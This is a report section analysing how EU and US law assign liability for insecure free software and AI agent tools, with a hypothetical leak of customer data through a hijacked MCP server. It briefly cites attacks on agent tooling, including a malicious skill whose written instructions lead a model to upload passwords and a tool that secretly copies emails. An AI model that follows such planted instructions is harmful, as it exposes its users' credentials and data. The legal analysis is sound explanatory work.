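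### What manufacturers owe

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places most of its duties on manufacturers, meaning people or companies that supply software or hardware commercially in the EU under their own name, even if they charge nothing for it. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) still gave that month as the start date in September 2026.

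A manufacturer must exercise *due diligence*, or reasonable care, when it builds other people's components into a product. This includes free software by volunteers. The Act's introduction lists four ways to do it and expects one or more of them, depending on the risk:

- check that the component carries the CE mark, the sign that its maker has declared it compliant;
- check that it receives regular security updates;
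- look it up in public databases of vulnerabilities;
- run additional security tests.

Only the last of these checks involves examining the component itself. The backdoored xz-utils releases would have passed the update and database checks in early March 2024, because the project released updates regularly and nobody had reported the backdoor. A regulator may well expect more than those two checks for a component that runs during logins, but no case has yet established how much more.

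The Act's requirements on repair are stronger. Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities in the whole product, including its components, for a support period of normally at least five years. A company would have to fix Log4Shell in a supported product even though the flaw was in somebody else's code. A manufacturer that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

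A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has written. This should help maintainers, who often receive reports without a usable patch. But if 200 manufacturers find the same flaw, all 200 have to report it, and one volunteer may have to read everything they send.

### Volunteers, stewards and hosts

The manufacturers' rules don't cover free software if its maker doesn't make money from it. The software stays exempt even if the maker publishes regular releases, accepts code contributions from companies, or takes donations without seeking a profit. It can lose the exemption if the maker charges more than cost for technical support or uses the software as a platform for selling other services. A hobbyist's MCP server is therefore exempt, but an email company that gives away a server to attract customers to its paid service is probably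 a manufacturer.

The Act has lighter rules for *open-source stewards*, organisations that give sustained support to particular free software meant for commercial use. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, seems to fit this description. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine it. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adds that stewards must report attacks to the extent that they help develop a product.

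Only an organisation can be a steward. If one person runs a project alone and earns nothing from it, nobody has a duty under the Act to keep it secure. The duty starts with the first company that builds the code into a product.

Hosting packages does not by itself count as supplying them, so npm and PyPI have no general duty under the Act to review what people upload. The Act covers remote processing only if a product's manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to work, so an independent remote MCP server may not be covered. A separate EU law covers cloud services, but generally only those run by medium-sized or larger companies, so a server run by two people could fall outside both laws.

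Skills are another doubtful case, because the Act defines software as computer code. The harmful part of a malicious skill is usually in its written instructions, and a court would have to decide whether plain English counts as code.

### The first weeks of mandatory reporting

One part of the Act already applies. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report when it learns that somebody is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that the product has suffered a severe incident. Severe incidents include any that put malicious code into the product or into a user's systems. The manufacturer files its reports through a single website, which passes them to a national response team and ENISA:

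1. It sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for an incident, within a month of the fuller notification.

It must also tell affected users.

The second attack on litellm, on 21 October 2026, came less than six weeks after these duties began. A company that had shipped the malicious version inside a product sold in the EU would probably have had to send a warning within a day of finding out. PyPI removed the release within about two hours, so the warning would have come too late to prevent downloads, but it could still have alerted companies that had not noticed they were affected.

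Manufacturers had little time to practise using the reporting website. Brombach wrote on 3 September that it was not yet available, and Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on 14 September that it was live. There seem to be no published figures on how many reports manufacturers have filed since. The reports go to authorities, and ENISA's first analysis of trends is not due until September 2028.

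The reporting period begins only when a manufacturer becomes aware of a problem, so the rules give companies no reason to search for flaws. They do remove one reason not to report, because filing a report does not in itself increase a company's liability.

### Liability without fault

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, which the EU corrected in May. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

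The new directive explicitly covers software. Its introduction, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, includes software that people use over the internet, so a commercial remote MCP server can be a product under the directive even if the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover it. Information is not a product, and neither is source code by itself. A skill that consists only of written advice might count as information, like an e-book.

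The EU Product Liability Directive exempts free software that people develop and supply outside a commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from a privacy professionals' association, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. When a company builds a volunteer's package into its own product, the company is liable for damage the package causes. It can't use the directive to make the volunteer reimburse it.

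A manufacturer can escape liability for a defect by proving that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but not by showing that it didn't look. Researchers had shown in 2016 how attackers could exploit JNDI lookups, so a company that shipped Log4j in 2020 would have struggled to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. A manufacturer also can't reduce its liability because a criminal contributed to the damage, or avoid it because the defect arrived in a later update that the manufacturer controlled.

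The two laws reinforce each other. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. From December 2027, a claimant who shows that a company ignored its duties under the Cyber Resilience Act may therefore have a much easier case.

The directive's main weakness is that it covers few kinds of damage. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Businesses can't claim for their own losses, and the directive doesn't list stolen data as damage. Most of the attacks on npm and PyPI described earlier stole passwords and keys, so the directive adds little pressure to prevent such attacks.

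The EU withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants the EU to try again. One difficulty they discuss is how to divide responsibility among the many companies behind an AI system.

### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that makes companies liable for insecure software. Victims mostly rely on contracts and on state law about negligence and defective products. Software licences usually disclaim responsibility, and courts in many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an article by the law firm Leake Andersson, calls the future of such claims uncertain.

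Agents make liability harder to assign. An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, and some scholars would hold an agent's user liable in the same way. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule applies only if the employee has broken a legal duty, and an AI agent has no legal duties.

Members of Congress have proposed several changes, but none is law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) describes the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue developers of AI systems over defective designs and missing warnings. Businesses that deploy the systems could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask a court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and able to pay. A business that gave an agent far more access than the agent needed might therefore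 face little liability.

A March 2026 discussion draft of a Senate bill would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were also considering a duty of care, in a draft that would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

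The SAFE AI Act is broader. Three members of the House published an outline of it on 19 November, and Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill itself as forthcoming. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

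A rule about models' unintended actions would probably miss many failures of agent tools. With postmark-mcp, the model sent the email as the user asked, and the tool secretly copied it. In the March litellm attack, malicious code ran without the model doing anything wrong. The rule would better fit a case in which a malicious skill led a model to upload passwords.

### A leak of customer data

A hypothetical shop in Spain with 20 employees connects an agent to its order database using a free MCP server that it found in a directory. A hobbyist wrote the server and published it on npm. Someone then steals the hobbyist's account and releases a new version that sends customers' names and addresses to an attacker.

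| Party | Likely exposure | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | High, under data protection law | How much checking a small firm owes |
| Author | Low | Whether careless account security counts as negligence |
| Registry | Low, as a host | What it owes after ignoring a warning |
| Directory | Low | Whether a "verified" label creates a duty |
| Agent company | Depends mostly on its contract with the shop | Whether listing a tool makes the company responsible for it |

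The shop has the clearest duties. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, it must protect customers' data with appropriate security and normally report a leak within 72 hours. Regulators can fine it, and customers can claim compensation. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a business in this position must prove its security was appropriate. The shop would find that difficult if it had given an unreviewed tool access to every order it had ever received.

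The agent company's liability depends partly on how the shop found the server. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for components connected to its product within its control, which includes authorising or consenting to a connection that somebody else makes. An agent company that lists a server in its own directory has arguably consented, but the argument is weaker if the shop typed in the address of a server that the company had never seen. Courts must also consider how a product can be expected to behave alongside other products, so an agent that lets every tool read everything might be defective in itself.

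None of this would help the shop's customers, because their data was stolen. If the server had instead deleted private photographs they had uploaded for printing, they could have had a claim under the directive.

A directory that reviews tools may take on more risk than one that doesn't, because the shop could argue that it relied on a "verified" label. Anthropic's warning that verification isn't a security audit would weaken that claim. If courts accepted the argument anyway, some directories would find it safer to stop reviewing.

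In the United States, the shop would probably bear most of the cost too. Every state requires businesses to tell people about leaks of certain kinds of personal data, though names and addresses alone often don't count. The shop's own claims would depend on its contract with the agent company and on the server's licence.

The law thus puts most of the loss on the party that can limit access most easily but is badly placed to review code. A shop with 20 employees won't hire a reviewer, but it might choose only tools whose suppliers accept responsibility in a contract. Those suppliers would then have a reason to pay for review.

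### Funding, paperwork and small projects

Supporters of liability expect it to make companies pay for the free software they use. In the earlier example of the free-rider problem, a $10,000 audit saved each of 5,000 companies $20, so 500 of them had to share the cost. If liability for customers' losses raised each company's saving to $200, 50 companies would be enough. No company would pay for the audit alone, but 50 can reach an agreement much more easily than 500.

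The Cyber Resilience Act allows the European Commission to set up voluntary programmes that certify the security of free software. Manufacturers, users or public bodies could pay for the certification, and one assessment could then support many companies' due diligence.

Critics expect companies to produce paperwork instead of reviewing components, which seems likely for components that look low-risk. The median project in He and colleagues' study had 161 direct and transitive dependencies, not counting developers' tools. Reading each for ten minutes would take about 27 hours, while a program can check update histories and vulnerability databases in minutes. Strict liability is a better incentive here because a record of completed checks doesn't excuse a defective product. However, this liability covers only the types of damage the directive lists.

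Critics also fear that companies will pass the work to volunteers. The Python Software Foundation warned in 2023 that an early draft of the Act could make it liable for other companies' products containing Python code, although it earned nothing from them. The final Act largely met this objection with its exemptions and lighter rules for stewards, but companies can still send questions to exempt maintainers. After Log4Shell, a large company that had no contract with Daniel Stenberg sent him a list of security questions and asked for answers within 24 hours. If 500 manufacturers each sent a maintainer questions that took half an hour to answer, the replies would take 250 hours.

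The third fear is that companies will avoid small projects. This would sometimes be useful, since a company that removes a dependency it barely needs has less to review. But a company may instead have an AI model write a replacement, which nobody outside the company can check. Small projects that lose their business users would also lose the people most likely to report bugs or offer money.

The due diligence rules don't apply until December 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how far any of this will happen. Much will depend on whether regulators accept an update history as evidence of sufficient care.

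If 10,000 manufacturers each spent an hour reviewing each of 161 packages, they would need about 1,220 full-time reviewers for a year, not counting updates. Sharing audits would reduce this number considerably. The Act acknowledges a shortage of cybersecurity skills and tells member states to promote training, but the authorities that enforce it and the laboratories that test products will recruit from the same small group as manufacturers. Until more people are trained, companies will compete for existing reviewers, and a manufacturer facing a €15 million fine can offer much higher pay than a registry that depends on donations.
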